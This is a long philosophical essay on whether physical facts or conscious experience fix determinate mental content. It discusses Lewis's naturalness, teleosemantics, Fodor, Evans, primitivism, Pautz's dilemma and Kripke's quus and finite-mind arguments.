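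So naturalness settles the quus case fairly clearly and the rabbit case less clearly. Williams allows that Quine's rabbit argument may leave limited indeterminacy, but he does not think this would be a disaster for Lewis, whose main aim was to exclude the wilder interpretations.

### Williams's arithmetical interpretation

Williams explains how naturalness counts against permuted interpretations, on which "cat" might refer to cherries. We describe a permuted interpretation by taking the ordinary one and adding an instruction to shift everything. If the shortest definition of a word's ordinary meaning has n symbols, the obvious definition of its shifted meaning has at least n + 1. A shorter definition might exist, for instance in a perfectly symmetrical universe, but the burden is on the sceptic to find one.

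Williams's own challenge uses a deviant interpretation that is not built from the ordinary one. His target is a theory that Lewis discusses in *Putnam's Paradox*, on which the correct interpretation of our words is the most natural one that makes everything we take for granted true. Suppose a community's whole theory of the world consists of "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". If "dog" applies to the number 0 but not to the number 1, and these two numbers are everything there is to talk about, then both sentences are true, although no dogs are involved.

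The logician Leon Henkin proved in 1949 that every consistent theory has an interpretation of this sort. If our everyday beliefs are consistent with there being exactly n things, we can interpret all our words as being about the numbers below n. Every predicate then applies to a finite list of numbers, so we could in principle write out the whole interpretation. Suppose this takes m logical connectives.

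The ordinary interpretation is extremely long too, because Lewis requires us to define "dog" in terms of fundamental physics. Nobody knows which is longer. Williams then imagines worlds that are like ours down to the quarks, but whose quarks consist of smaller particles, which consist of still smaller ones. Each new layer makes the definition of "dog" longer, while m stays the same. In a world with enough layers, the arithmetical interpretation is the shorter one, so people who talk and act exactly as we do are talking about numbers. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean and points out that we cannot be sure ours isn't one of them.

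Williams mentions two ways to avoid the problem. We could allow that being a dog is natural in its own right, however long its definition in terms of physics. Or we could return to Lewis's other theory of language, which starts from conventions among speakers. Williams does not claim to have refuted that theory.

### Doubts about reference magnetism

Reference magnetism is the idea that natural properties attract our words. Schwarz argues that Lewis never really believed it. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz defends this reading against Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride, who think they have decisive evidence that he did. The historical dispute matters here because the theory Schwarz attributes to Lewis is better than the one Williams attacks.

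On that theory, thoughts get their contents before words do. Members of a community speak English if they have a convention of uttering "It's raining" only when they believe that it is raining, and likewise for other sentences. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson agrees with Schwarz on this much and explains the role of naturalness. On this account, a good interpretation makes a person reasonable, given the life she has led, and naturalness matters to content only because it affects what it is reasonable to believe.

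Lewis's main example uses the word "grue", which Nelson Goodman invented in the 1950s. An object that the speaker could already have come across is grue if it is green, and any other object is grue if it is blue. Suppose a woman who has seen many green emeralds, and none of any other colour, says "All emeralds are green". Her evidence makes it reasonable to believe that all emeralds are green, and it would be bizarre to conclude that the ones she could not yet have come across are blue. An interpretation on which she believes that all emeralds are grue therefore makes her irrational for no reason, and on Lewis's view that is enough to make the interpretation false.

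Weatherson uses the same idea against the arithmetical interpretation. O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. The walk makes sense if the sentence means that the beer is in the fridge, but it needs some other explanation if the sentence states a fact about numbers. Michael Morreau suggested that the walk might be a reply in a complicated sign language. Weatherson answers with an example of an action that takes more effort. When he heard Mayor Bloomberg announce the evacuation of Lower Manhattan before a hurricane, he packed up and left with an infant, which nobody would do to make a point about arithmetic. Pautz also adopts parts of Lewis's account, although he gives the basic role to sensory experience.

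This reply is very effective against kangaroo soup, grue and numbers, because in each case the evidence supports one belief and not its rival. But it does not help with undetached rabbit parts, because anyone who has good reason to believe that a rabbit is there has equally good reason to believe that undetached rabbit parts are there. Lewis would have said that these are the same belief, since he took contents to be sets of possibilities. Schwarz adds that Lewis was not much worried about which objects the words in a sentence stand for. Philosophers who think that the two beliefs are different need another answer.

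Schwarz also doubts that Lewis needed naturalness at all. A saucer of mud is no less natural than a saucer of soup, so something else must explain why nobody has a basic desire for mud. Perhaps the explanation is just a principle that people don't want such things, and similar principles could exclude the kangaroo. The principle cannot simply be that other people are like us, because a theory of content would then rely on the contents of our own minds. It has to list particular beliefs and desires that people tend to have. A list that includes plus and leaves out quus would give the right result but would not explain it.

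According to premise 2, two people could be physically alike and think different things. A defender of the premise might object that principles about what is reasonable are not physical facts. But if the principles hold necessarily, as Lewis's theory requires, they hold for both people and cannot make their thoughts differ.

### What the frog's eye is for

Teleosemantics is the view that biological or learned function fixes content. It grew partly out of Fred Dretske's work on information. On Dretske's 1981 definition, as set out in Brandl's *Intentionality, Information, and Experience*, a signal carries the information that something is F if its probability of being F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. Thoughts can be false, although information in this sense cannot. Function allows for error, because a heart still has the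 function of pumping blood when it fails to pump.

The standard example is the frog. Certain cells in its eye respond to small dark things that move across its field of view, and the frog then snaps. Usually it gets a fly, but it will also snap at a small lead pellet. Whether it has made a mistake about the pellet depends on what the state in its brain represents, and the leading theorists disagree:

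- Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The cells indicate small dark moving things, but in a pond without pellets they also indicate flies. In 1986 he accepted that function leaves the content of such simple creatures unsettled, and he looked for settled contents in animals that can learn new signs of the same thing.
- Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal. Snapping and swallowing helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food at the end of the tongue, so the content is frog food, and the pellet is a mistake.
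- Karen Neander looks at what the cells respond to. Their function is to react to something small, dark and moving, so the frog is right about the pellet and merely unlucky.
- David Papineau thinks that settled content requires separate beliefs and desires. A desire is for the result that it exists to bring about, and a belief is true when actions based on it would satisfy the desires behind them. A frog has no such division, so he is willing to leave its content unsettled.

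Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines several of these ideas. Shea starts from outcomes that a creature can reach in varied conditions and that evolution, learning or survival has stabilised. He takes the content of a state to be the condition whose link with the state most directly explains how the creature achieves such an outcome. This would seem to favour food over dark specks as the content of the frog's state. But Shea confines his theory to representations below the level of the whole person, such as those that guide a reaching arm, and does not offer it as an account of conscious thoughts, which are the subject of premise 2.

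Function can distinguish properties that usually occur together, as Elliott Sober showed in 1984 with a child's toy. The toy is a tube with several layers inside, each with smaller holes than the one above, so only the smallest balls reach the bottom when it is shaken. All the smallest balls happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. It would have let small red balls through but not large green ones. Similarly, flies don't always occur together with dark specks or with food, and there is a fact about which property was responsible for each stage of the frog's success. Theorists disagree about which stage fixes the content.

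No fox could catch a rabbit without also catching undetached rabbit parts, or catch the parts without the rabbit. In the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Dan Ryder replies that the best explanation of why a visual system evolved to track things mentions whole objects and not their parts. He adds that protons, not undetached parts of protons, attract electrons. He admits that this assumes that some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others for explaining causes. So teleosemantics needs something like Lewis's ranking to distinguish rabbits from their undetached parts.

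The appeal to biological function does better with Kripke's puzzle. In a 1990 paper, Millikan discussed male hoverflies, which chase females by turning through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across the eye. Hoverflies have not met every possible angle, so we can invent a rule that matches the real one in every past chase but differs in other cases. Millikan replies that the clause adding this difference does nothing to explain why the ancestors of today's hoverflies caught their mates, so following it is not what the mechanism is for. A hoverfly that turns the wrong way goes wrong because its mechanism fails to do what it is for, and we can say this without mentioning meaning. Defenders of dispositions needed such an account to distinguish a procedure for adding from its breakdowns.

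It is less obvious that the function covers all the numbers that addition covers. No pupil has benefited from being able to add numbers too long to write down. Her teachers' corrections explain why she adds, but they explain equally well why she adds numbers of a manageable size. We prefer the first description because it is simpler, which is again a preference for the more natural rule.

### Fodor's and Evans's tests

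Fodor rejected teleosemantics because he thought natural selection could not determine whether a mental state is about flies or dark specks. He tried to explain error by comparing causal laws. On a dark night a cow may cause someone to think "horse". Cows would not cause this thought if horses did not, but horses would still cause it if cows did not. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and he held that a thought is about the cause on which its other causes depend. The thought caused by the cow therefore means "horse" and not "horse or cow on a dark night".

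The method fails for rabbits because we cannot break the link with rabbits while keeping the link with undetached rabbit parts, or the reverse. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor turned to how concepts combine. Nothing is both a whole rabbit and a mere part of one, so a speaker who means different things by "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" will refuse to call anything "a rabbit and an undetached rabbit part". If both expressions applied to the same parts, she ought to accept that description.

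Her refusal suggests that the two expressions apply to different things, but not which expression applies to which things. She would still refuse if the first applied to parts and the second to rabbits. The test also assumes that her word "and" means *and*, which Fodor thought he could establish from the inferences she draws. Quine would have asked whether we could interpret that word differently too. Daniel Weiskopf, another contributor to the blog discussion, credits the problem to Gary Gates, to whom Fodor was replying. Weiskopf thinks Gates made a good case against Fodor's solution and its most plausible variants.

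In "Identity and Predication" (1975), Gareth Evans had already asked how Quine's rival translations of "gavagai" would affect the translation of other words. Suppose the speakers have a word that they apply to snow and white stones, and that they combine with "gavagai" to talk about white rabbits. When a brown rabbit with one white foot runs past, they deny that there is a white gavagai. If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts, they should have agreed, because the foot is a white undetached rabbit part. We could rescue the translation by saying that "white", when combined with "gavagai", applies to a part only if the whole rabbit is white. But then either "white" has to work differently with stones and huts, or it always means something like "part of a white whole", and we have to list the wholes, which are the rabbits, stones and huts that the ordinary translation mentioned from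 the start.

This example is not a problem for rabbit stages, since a momentary stage of a white rabbit is also white. A problem for them would need a phrase such as "has grown", which is true of an animal but not of something that exists only for a moment. As with "osa", Quine's defender can always adjust the translation, in this case to "is a stage of an animal that has grown".

Evans replied that a translation manual only has to match sentences with sentences, whereas a theory of meaning has to explain how speakers understand new combinations of familiar words. On that standard, a theory that gives "white" the same role in every combination is better than one that needs constant adjustments. This answers the puzzle about rabbit parts if the better theory is also the true one, but if the rival theories are equally true, it shows only that they are clumsier. Lewis had an argument that the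 better theory is the true one, since he thought that what words mean is whatever the best theory assigns to them.

### Intentionality as basic

Someone could give up all these attempts and still reject the argument's conclusion. Primitivists hold that intentionality in general is basic. Kripke discussed the narrower view that meaning plus is basic, and called it desperate. Physicists already accept some properties as basic, and primitivists add intentionality to them. If thinking of plus is a basic state, then a person in that state is thinking of plus and not of quus, and nothing further has to make this so.

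Boghossian defended a view of this kind in "The Rule-Following Considerations" (1989). He thought Kripke had raised serious problems for attempts to reduce meaning to something else, but had not shown anything wrong with meaning itself. Kripke had called such a view desperate, and Boghossian replied, in effect, that we should expect a fact about meaning to look mysterious if we describe it in terms that leave meaning out.

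Pautz uses primitivism against premise 3. He observes that if intentionality is irreducible, as Brentano claimed, thoughts can have determinate content without any cognitive phenomenology. Quine had taken the same claim to show that talk of intentionality was baseless. Brentano is an awkward example for Pautz's purpose, and Boghossian is a better one. On one of the two readings that Brandl discusses, Brentano regarded being directed at an object as a basic feature of experience itself, which is closer to the phenomenal intentionality theory than to a view on which consciousness plays no part.

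Primitivism leaves a set of laws unexplained. Physical duplicates of a person presumably think what she thinks, at least in a world with the same laws as ours, and the primitivist has to accept this as a brute fact. Defenders of the argument from determinate content cannot easily object to this. Pautz notes that Graham, Horgan and Tienson also say little about how cognitive phenomenology is related to the physical world, and that their remarks suggest they take it as basic too. Defenders can still say that everyone has to account for consciousness anyway, whereas the primitivist adds a further mystery. This reply is fair only if thinking has a phenomenal character beyond the sensory kind, since otherwise they have added a mystery as well.

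### How much Pautz's complaint proves

Pautz objects that Graham, Horgan and Tienson argue by elimination but have not eliminated the physicalist answers. He does not defend those answers himself. He agrees with William Lycan, who has spoken of the "dismal failure" of existing attempts to explain intentionality by relations between the brain and its surroundings, and he describes that whole programme as stagnant.

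There is something close to a general reason to doubt one large family of theories, those on which content consists in a causal or informational link. Frances Egan points out in the blog discussion that the physical relations these theories use hold between a mental state and both cows and undetached cow parts. The link alone therefore cannot determine which of them the state is about, and Egan doubts that minor changes would help. This is a strong case against Dretske's and Fodor's theories as accounts of a walker's thought about a rabbit, but it does not apply to interpretations that use naturalness or rationality.

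Lewis's theory is therefore the most important one that defenders of premise 2 have yet to refute. To refute it, they would have to show that no objective ranking of contents exists, or that physical duplicates could differ in content despite such a ranking. Piccinini thinks the wider project is better described as incomplete than as a failure, and a history of unfinished theories is weak evidence that nobody could finish one. However, Lewis and his successors have not shown how to measure naturalness, on which their theories depend heavily.

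Physical facts could also rule out cherries, numbers and quus but leave a tie between rabbits and rabbit stages. Premise 2 would then be true only of the choice between rabbits and rabbit stages, and consciousness would have much less to settle. For the argument to work, premise 1 would have to be true of that choice too, meaning there would have to be a fact that the walker is thinking of an animal and not of a moment in its life.

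## How conscious experience is supposed to fix content

If the physical facts leave open whether the walker is thinking of a rabbit or of a moment in its life, defenders of the argument have to explain how her experience settles which it is. Their accounts differ widely, but most start from perception, where it is easiest to accept that an experience has a content of its own.

### From seeing to thinking

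Horgan and Tienson use the example of seeing a picture that hangs crooked. The experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of the viewer and it hangs crooked. The experience has this condition without anyone having to interpret it, because presenting the scene in that way is part of what the experience is like. If the viewer checks, he may find that the picture is straight and an irregular wall misled him, or that there is only a hologram. He can discover the mistake because the experience had already settled what the scene would have to be like for the experience to be accurate.

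Horgan and Tienson then make a similar claim about thinking. They distinguish two aspects of what it is like to think that rabbits have tails, one belonging to the content and the other to the attitude. When a person goes from believing that rabbits have tails to wondering whether they do, the first aspect remains and the second changes. They also say that phenomenal character determines content "constitutively", meaning that a thought has its content by virtue of what it is like to think it, and not just that a law of nature links certain feelings to certain thoughts.

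Graham, Horgan and Tienson apply this to Quine's puzzle. They hold that what it is like to think "Lo, a rabbit" makes the thought about a rabbit rather than undetached rabbit parts. A sceptic will say that the two thoughts differ only in their words, which sound different in inner speech. Horgan and Tienson reply that many conscious thoughts come without words. Someone working in a garage may reach for a tool that is out of sight, aware that it is in a certain cabinet, while using words only for a conversation about philosophy. This is a good example of a thought without inner speech, but the person may still have a faint image of the cabinet.

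The argument most needs the comparison with perception to show how experience fixes content, and that is where the comparison is weakest. We can point to the apparent tilt of the frame as what makes a visual experience an experience of something crooked. It is much harder to point to a feature of thinking "rabbit" that excludes undetached rabbit parts. Pautz complains that defenders offer little more than the assertion that cognitive phenomenology determines content.

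### Strawson, Searle and Loar on what experience adds

Strawson accepts that his account is short. He asks how cognitive experience could ever deliver a determinate content and answers, "It just can." He adds that if God could see the cognitive experience of a woman thinking about a rabbit, and also knew her causal circumstances, God would know what she was thinking about. If she were thinking about the number two, God would not need to know her circumstances, since numbers do not cause anything.

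This division of labour is meant to help with a problem for purely causal theories, which is that causation alone does not single out one link in the chain leading to a thought. A thought about a cow is caused by the cow, but also by the light the cow reflects, the resulting activity in the thinker's retina, the cow's parents and, much further back, the Big Bang. Pitt thinks that Strawson, Searle, and Graham, Horgan and Tienson share the idea that a concept is about whatever the thinker takes it to be about, and that taking is a way of experiencing. The woman takes her thought to be about a cow, not about light, and she can tell this from the inside.

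Searle calls the way a thought presents its object the thought's "aspectual shape". He held that a state can have an aspectual shape only if it is conscious or could become conscious. Pitt gives an example of why causes might not be enough to fix content. Every triangle has both three angles and three sides, so evolution or learning that depended on contact with triangles could not have favoured one property over the other. Yet we can think about a figure's having three angles without thinking about its sides.

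A physicalist has a fairly good answer to this example. The two thoughts have different parts, since one contains the concept of an angle and the other the concept of a side. We use those concepts separately to think about many things besides triangles. This answer works less easily for rabbits and their undetached parts, because the concept of a rabbit does not seem to be built out of simpler concepts in the same way.

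Loar, unlike Strawson and Pitt, tried to derive all inner directedness from the senses. On his account, a visual experience is directed at objects and spaces in its own right, and a concept such as "that animal" gets its directedness from a perception that forms part of it. Concepts such as "mother" and "child" get theirs through their links with perceptual concepts. Loar thought that the links alone would be "too blank" to make up what we find when we think. He also accepted that a person cannot always see a concept's whole content in one introspective glance and may have to follow its links to other concepts.

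In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt objects that a concept cannot contain a perception, any more than a sound can contain a smell. He also doubts that sensory experience could supply the content of concepts such as causal necessity, an infinitesimal or a transfinite ordinal (a kind of infinite number). Hume had already pointed out that we see one event follow another but never see that it must. Loar could answer the first objection by saying that perceptions are only connected to concepts, not parts of them. The second is harder for Loar, because he needs what he calls blank links to connect sights and sounds to concepts of infinity. Pitt concludes that thinking has a phenomenal character of its own.

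### Whether the experience is the content or produces it

Defenders who accept cognitive phenomenology disagree about how character and content are related, and some leave the relation unclear. On a grounding view, character is distinct from content and produces it. On an identity view, they are the same thing.

Pautz describes an extreme grounding view, on which the phenomenal character of thinking that two plus two equals four is completely simple, as G. E. Moore thought goodness was. Nothing more can be said about what it is to have that character, yet anyone who has it thinks that two plus two equals four. A grounding view fits the claim that a thought has its content *because* of what it is like. It also allows two people to think the same thing even if thinking it feels different to each of them, since different characters could ground the same content. But it does not explain why a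 given character goes with a thought about addition rather than one about quus, and on the extreme version nothing in the character could explain this.

On one form of identity view, which Pautz discusses, a content is an abstract object, such as the proposition that two plus two equals four, and having a certain phenomenal character is the same thing as standing in a relation like believing to that object. This would explain why the character changes whenever the content or the attitude does, without needing a law to connect character with content. But identity views have a surprising consequence. If two people say "Aristotle was smart" and what it is like to think this differs slightly between them, their narrow contents must also differ slightly, even if both are thinking of the same man.

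Pitt's view is more radical. He identifies contents with types of experience, and denies that a thinker has to be related to a separate content. On his view, conceptual thinking is a kind of experience, and the content *rabbit* is one type of it, just as scarlet is one type of colour. A person who thinks of a rabbit has an experience of that type. He also treats plus and quus as two types of experience that a person can tell apart by introspection.

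This leaves open how an experience applies to anything in the world. The concept of a rabbit has to apply to rabbits, and the concept of addition has to apply so that 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57. Pitt holds that a concept describes a property and applies to whatever has it. He takes the relation between the experience and the property to be basic, and says that describing properties is just what this kind of experience does. His identity view therefore explains why no further fact has to connect an experience with its content. But the fact that Kripke's sceptic demanded, which makes one answer right and the other wrong, depends on the basic relation between that content and the world.

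An identity view also makes it harder to say that consciousness comes first, because if the character and the content are one thing, neither can explain the other. Pautz rejects the claim that phenomenology is prior to intentionality even for sensory experience. A defender of an identity view can still say that consciousness is the source of all other content, such as the content of a sleeping person's beliefs.

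### Pautz's dilemma

This leaves open how the phenomenal character of thinking is related to the brain. Pautz argues that every answer requires the defenders to give up something they want. Let P be the phenomenal character that supposedly makes it the case that someone believes that two plus two equals four. Either P is a physical or functional property, or it is something else.

Suppose first that P is a pattern of brain activity, which Pautz calls M. Then anything with M believes that two plus two equals four, including a brain that formed by accident and has always been in a vat. This brain lacks the causes, behaviour and history that physicalist theories of content would use to connect it with the number four or with groups of four things. Pautz argues that no general rule leads from firing rates and internal wiring alone to a particular number. The defender would have to say that M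 is about addition and not quus, and that nothing explains why.

A few neurons could also produce M while having no influence on counting, on images of groups or on anything else the person does. M could even play the role that the belief that five plus five equals ten normally plays in someone's mental life. Pautz finds it absurd that such a person would still believe that two plus two equals four just because M was present.

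The alternative is that P is a functional property, which a person has because of how her states are related to her surroundings, to each other and to what she does. It might be the same property that Lewis or Fodor would have said makes up the belief. Kriegel is attracted to a view of this sort. It explains clearly how the character fixes content, but Pautz objects that it still faces Quine's and Kripke's puzzles in full. If the functional facts cannot distinguish addition from a quus-like function that differs only for enormous numbers, they still cannot do so if some of them are also feelings. A defender of this view and an ordinary physicalist would agree about all the facts, so any solution open to one would be open to the other. Graham, Horgan and Tienson cannot take this option, because they say that physical facts of this kind do not fix content.

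Suppose instead that P is neither physical nor functional. Her having P is still not a coincidence, since something about her brain reliably goes with it. So there must be a true principle that anyone with a certain physical property F also has P, and a great many similar principles for other thoughts, none of them explained by anything more basic. Pautz calls these principles "danglers", a word he takes from J. J. C. Smart, because they hang from the rest of our theory of the world without being part of its structure.

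Danglers could be laws of nature, which is dualism. There would then be possible worlds with the same physics but without these laws, where people behave exactly as we do but lack the experience. Danglers could instead hold in every possible world, so that no such people are possible. Pautz calls this position primitivist physicalism and notes that it contains the same basic properties as dualism. Either way, he says, the defender has answered Kripke by greatly increasing the number of basic principles. Primitivists already give this answer, and the defenders have only added that the basic fact has a feel.

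### Replies open to the defenders

Dualism is the most direct reply, and Graham, Horgan and Tienson have admitted that their position may amount to it. Many philosophers think we need basic laws to connect brains with experiences of colour and pain. If so, a few more for thought may not seem outrageous. Pautz also takes sensory experience to be irreducible, so his own theory needs such laws. He accepts this but argues that the defenders need all of his laws and many more. He hopes that a handful of principles will cover sensory experience, because its correlations with the physical may turn out to be systematic.

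The defenders could hope for the same economy, with laws for simple concepts and a general principle about how experiences of those concepts combine, instead of a separate law for every thought. Until they propose such laws, though, nobody can tell how many they would need. Pautz's objection is therefore a reason to prefer a simpler theory if one works as well, and he agrees that it is not decisive.

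Pitt refuses to choose between dualism and physicalism. He points out that nerve cells carry much the same kind of electrical signal whether it begins in the eye or the ear. Our sense organs, he says, are like doorbells, which ring the same way whoever is on the porch. Nobody knows why activity in one part of the brain comes with sight and activity in another with sound. So we should not expect anyone to explain why some activity comes with the experience of thinking about rabbits, and we can study that experience without an explanation. This is a fair answer to the demand that defenders explain their danglers, but it doesn't address the complaint that they have too many.

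Dualism also raises a difficulty for thought in particular. If events in the brain are enough to make a woman say "125", it is unclear what difference the content of her thought makes. Pitt suggests that conscious thought shapes the brain over time. A logic student learns the rule that "if p, then q" counts as true whenever p is false. At first she applies the rule deliberately. After enough practice the answer comes to her, because her brain now goes from one state to the next without conscious inference. On Pitt's view, the brain states have no content of their own, but they are connected as they are because of the contents she practised with. Pitt admits that this doesn't explain how a conscious thought could change the brain.

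Another reply concerns the claim that the experience is enough by itself. If P guarantees the belief that two plus two equals four, then a baby who somehow had P for a few seconds would believe it, although she cannot count. Charles Siewert, another defender of cognitive phenomenology, answers that this case is impossible because such experiences do not come one at a time. Horgan and Tienson also write in one place that the thinker must have a rich enough network of other states. Pautz objects that if P is distinct from all sensory experience, we should expect it to be able to occur without any of the usual sensory background, just as people can see without being able to hear.

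He also offers the defenders their best reply. Some philosophers think that anything with mass must behave in certain ways under forces, although having mass is not the same as behaving in those ways. Perhaps the experience of thinking about addition likewise has to come with abilities such as counting. This reply is coherent, but it adds a second set of unexplained principles to the ones that connect experience with the brain. It also raises the suspicion that the abilities and sensory experiences are enough to fix what the thought is about, without the supposed extra experience.

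### Karl and the round thing

Pautz develops that suspicion in his own theory, phenomenal functionalism. He agrees with Quine that facts about behaviour and function do not fix determinate content, so he accepts something close to premise 2. He rejects premise 3 because he thinks sensory experience can settle what those facts leave open. His theory combines irreducible sensory experiences with Lewis's idea that people believe and want whatever the best interpretation assigns to them.

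Karl is standing in front of something round and reaches for it. Suppose that it is also red. We can interpret him in at least three ways:

| Karl's experience | His belief about what is in front of him | What he wants | Does reaching make sense? | Does his experience support the belief? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As of something round and red | Something round and red | Something round and red | Yes | Yes |
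| As of something round and red | A saucer of mud | A saucer of mud | Yes | No |
| As of something round and green | Something round and green | Something round and green | Yes | Yes |

An experience is "as of" something round if something round seems to be there, whether or not it is. Lewis's principle that people mostly do what would serve their desires allows all three interpretations. His principle that people tend to have reasonable beliefs, given their evidence, excludes the saucer-of-mud interpretation but not the green one, which changes Karl's evidence to match his belief. We also cannot object that the green interpretation gives Karl an odd desire, because wanting something green is no odder than wanting something red.

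To rule out the green interpretation, we need to know what Karl's evidence is before we interpret his beliefs. Pautz calls this the problem of evidence and thinks Lewis overlooked it. Lewis wrote as if Karl's evidence were one of the physical facts about him. But the evidence depends on what his experiences are like, and many philosophers, Pautz included, hold that what experiences are like depends on what they represent. So we would have to solve the puzzle of content for experiences before we could use them to solve it for beliefs.

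Some of Lewis's remarks suggest a causal solution, on which an experience as of something red is a state that red things such as pillar boxes typically cause. That would rule out the green interpretation. Pautz rejects this solution mainly because causal chains have too many links, as in the case of the cow, and because many states that red things cause are not experiences. He also thinks research on perception and the brain shows that the character of an experience depends on what happens inside the perceiver in a way that a causal theory cannot allow.

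He therefore takes it as a basic fact that Karl has an experience as of something round and red. Brain events cause the experience, but we cannot reduce its being about roundness and redness to anything physical. Given this experience, the principles about reasonable belief and sensible action imply that Karl believes there is something round and red in front of him, because that belief fits his experience and explains why he reaches. The theory does not need a further experience of *thinking* that the thing is round.

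The theory can say the same about Karl if he is a brain in a vat. He has no arm to move, but he tries to reach and has the experience of reaching. On the best interpretation, he still believes, falsely, that something round is there. Pautz suggests that in this case Karl's word "round" might get its meaning from his accepting something like "round is *that* shape", with his experience supplying the shape.

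On this view, consciousness is still the source of determinate content. People who had no experiences but were otherwise as much like us as possible would have no experiential evidence. Nothing would then make one belief more reasonable for them than another, and strange interpretations of their beliefs would fit as well as ordinary ones. Pautz counts it as an advantage that he can explain why such people would have no determinate beliefs, while other defenders of phenomenal intentionality tend to assert this without explaining it.

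### Numbers and rabbits without cognitive phenomenology

Thoughts about arithmetic are harder for the theory to explain than thoughts about round things, since there is no experience as of addition. Pautz says that the sentence "2 + 2 = 4" may get its content from how people use it, which inferences they draw from it, and the fact that plus is more natural than quus. A person then believes that two plus two equals four because she understands and accepts the sentence. This puts language before thought, the reverse of the order Lewis preferred. Experience plays only a background role, and the answer to Kripke is mostly the one Lewis gave.

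This exposes Pautz to an objection that Horgan and Graham have raised against Lewis, which asks what makes naturalness relevant to meaning. Pautz replies on Lewis's behalf that reference just is a relation involving naturalness, and that identities do not need explaining. The reply is reasonable, but Pitt can use it too. If nobody has to explain why reference is a relation involving naturalness, nobody has to explain why the content *rabbit* is a type of experience. The choice between the theories then depends on which identity we have better reason to believe. Pautz also admits that his theory is incomplete until someone says what makes an interpretation the best one.

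Pautz appeals to attention to explain the rabbit case. A hunter who looks at a rabbit and says "Lo, a rabbit" has a visual experience of focusing on the whole animal rather than a part of it. Pautz takes this to be a sensory difference, so we do not need a special experience of thinking "rabbit" to account for it. Pitt's remarks about perception count against this. He says that seeing an elephant is also, unproblematically, seeing a collection of undetached elephant parts and a stage in an elephant's life. He thinks these distinctions matter to what we think about, not to what we see.

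Attention distinguishes the whole rabbit from its ear. But anyone who attends to the whole rabbit is also attending to all of its parts joined together, and at any moment to the current stage of its life. Sensory experience therefore seems to exclude only the easiest of Quine's rival interpretations. Pautz would have to rely on naturalness to exclude the others, and naturalness is a weak reason for preferring rabbits to rabbit stages.

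## Whether an experience can settle infinitely many cases

Nobody can look at addition the way a hunter can look at a rabbit. Whatever makes it true that the woman in Kripke's puzzle means plus must also settle the right answers to sums that nobody will ever do. Kripke asked whether an experience could do this and gave two arguments that it could not, one about feelings and the other about any state a finite mind could be in.

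### The headache

Kripke supposes that there is an experience of meaning addition, with a special quality that each of us knows by introspection, as we know the quality of a headache. He argues that even if someone had this experience whenever she thought of the "+" sign, it would not help her work out whether she ought to answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 + 57. A headache would not indicate which answer is right, and neither would a more unusual sensation.

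The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains Kripke's standard, which is that whatever fact makes her mean plus must in some sense contain directions for each new sum, because otherwise her answer of 125 would be arbitrary. A sensation contains no directions, so it fails this standard.

The idea comes from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which gives several examples of something coming to mind without settling how a word applies. A picture of a cube may come to mind whenever a person hears "cube". Wittgenstein points out that this picture can be projected in a way that also fits a triangular prism, even though it seems to rule out calling the prism a cube. He also wrote that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Strawson was contradicting this remark when he said that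 God would know.

*The Rule-Following Problem Problem and Its Solution* criticises Kripke and other commentators for missing that *rule-following* can also mean a public process rather than something that happens in the mind. On its reading, Wittgenstein thought of rule-following this way, so whatever happens in a person's consciousness is irrelevant to the connection between the rule and what she does. If so, no experience could help, whether or not it was like a headache. But defenders of phenomenal intentionality would reject this conception of rule-following, and Kripke's version of the problem is a better test of their view because he lets them propose any private state they like.

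Kripke's question about the headache conflates two questions that Wright (2012) separates. One is which rule a person is following, and the other is what a rule she already grasps requires of her in a new case. The argument from determinate content is only about the first question. A person can think of the ten-billionth prime number, and there is a fact about which number that is, even though her thought doesn't help her find it. So a defender can admit that the experience of meaning plus would not help the woman calculate, as long as the experience makes 125 the right answer.

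### The finite mind

Kripke also considers the suggestion that meaning plus is a basic state, unlike a headache or any other sensation. He calls the suggestion desperate and argues that there may be no such state. It would have to be a finite state of a finite mind. The woman does not think of every sum when she means plus, since there are infinitely many, so the state has to cover them all without listing them. Kripke asks whether we can conceive of a finite state that could not be interpreted in a quus-like way.

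He has in mind a state with no special feel, but the argument applies just as well to experiences. The experience of thinking that two plus two equals four lasts about a second and depends on a finite brain.

An infinite object outside the mind does not solve the problem. Gottlob Frege held that people grasp "senses", which are abstract objects that exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. The sense of "plus" could determine every sum. But Kripke replies that something has to make it true that the woman grasps this sense and not the sense of "quus", and her grasping it is again a state of a finite mind. Pautz discusses a view that faces the same difficulty, on which having a certain phenomenal character is the same thing as standing in a relation to an abstract proposition. The proposition can cover infinitely many cases, but we still need to know what relates her to that proposition rather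 than another.

*Meaning Without Representation* reproduces Soames's list of the premises in Kripke's reasoning. One is that meaning addition is not a primitive fact. Kripke supports this premise with little more than the finite-mind argument and a complaint that we could not explain how people know they are in such a state.

### Seeing that something is round

The main reply to the headache argument is that Kripke considered the wrong kind of experience. He had a raw feel in mind, but a perceptual experience, such as that of the crooked picture, seems to be accurate or inaccurate in itself. According to Papic, Charles Siewert argued in 1998 that this is because what the experience is like makes the world seem a certain way, and the world either is that way or isn't.

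Suppose a woman looks at a plate and it looks round. Her experience is accurate only if the plate is round. She could have had the same kind of experience in front of a coin, a well or a wheel that nobody will ever build, and it would have been accurate only if that thing was round. The condition therefore applies to infinitely many possible things, although the experience is finite and she has not thought about anything but the plate. If this is right, it helps answer both of Kripke's arguments, because a finite state can settle infinitely many cases without anyone interpreting it.

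A sceptic could extend Kripke's argument about addition to roundness. A thing is "quound" if it is round and less than a light year across, or square and at least a light year across. Every round thing that has looked round to the woman was also quound, so the sceptic can ask what makes her experience one of roundness rather than quoundness. The defender can answer that the plate's edge looks equally curved all the way round, and that nothing in the way it looks corresponds to being square or to a size at which the condition changes. This answer is plausible, but only to someone who already accepts that the experience presents her with a shape.

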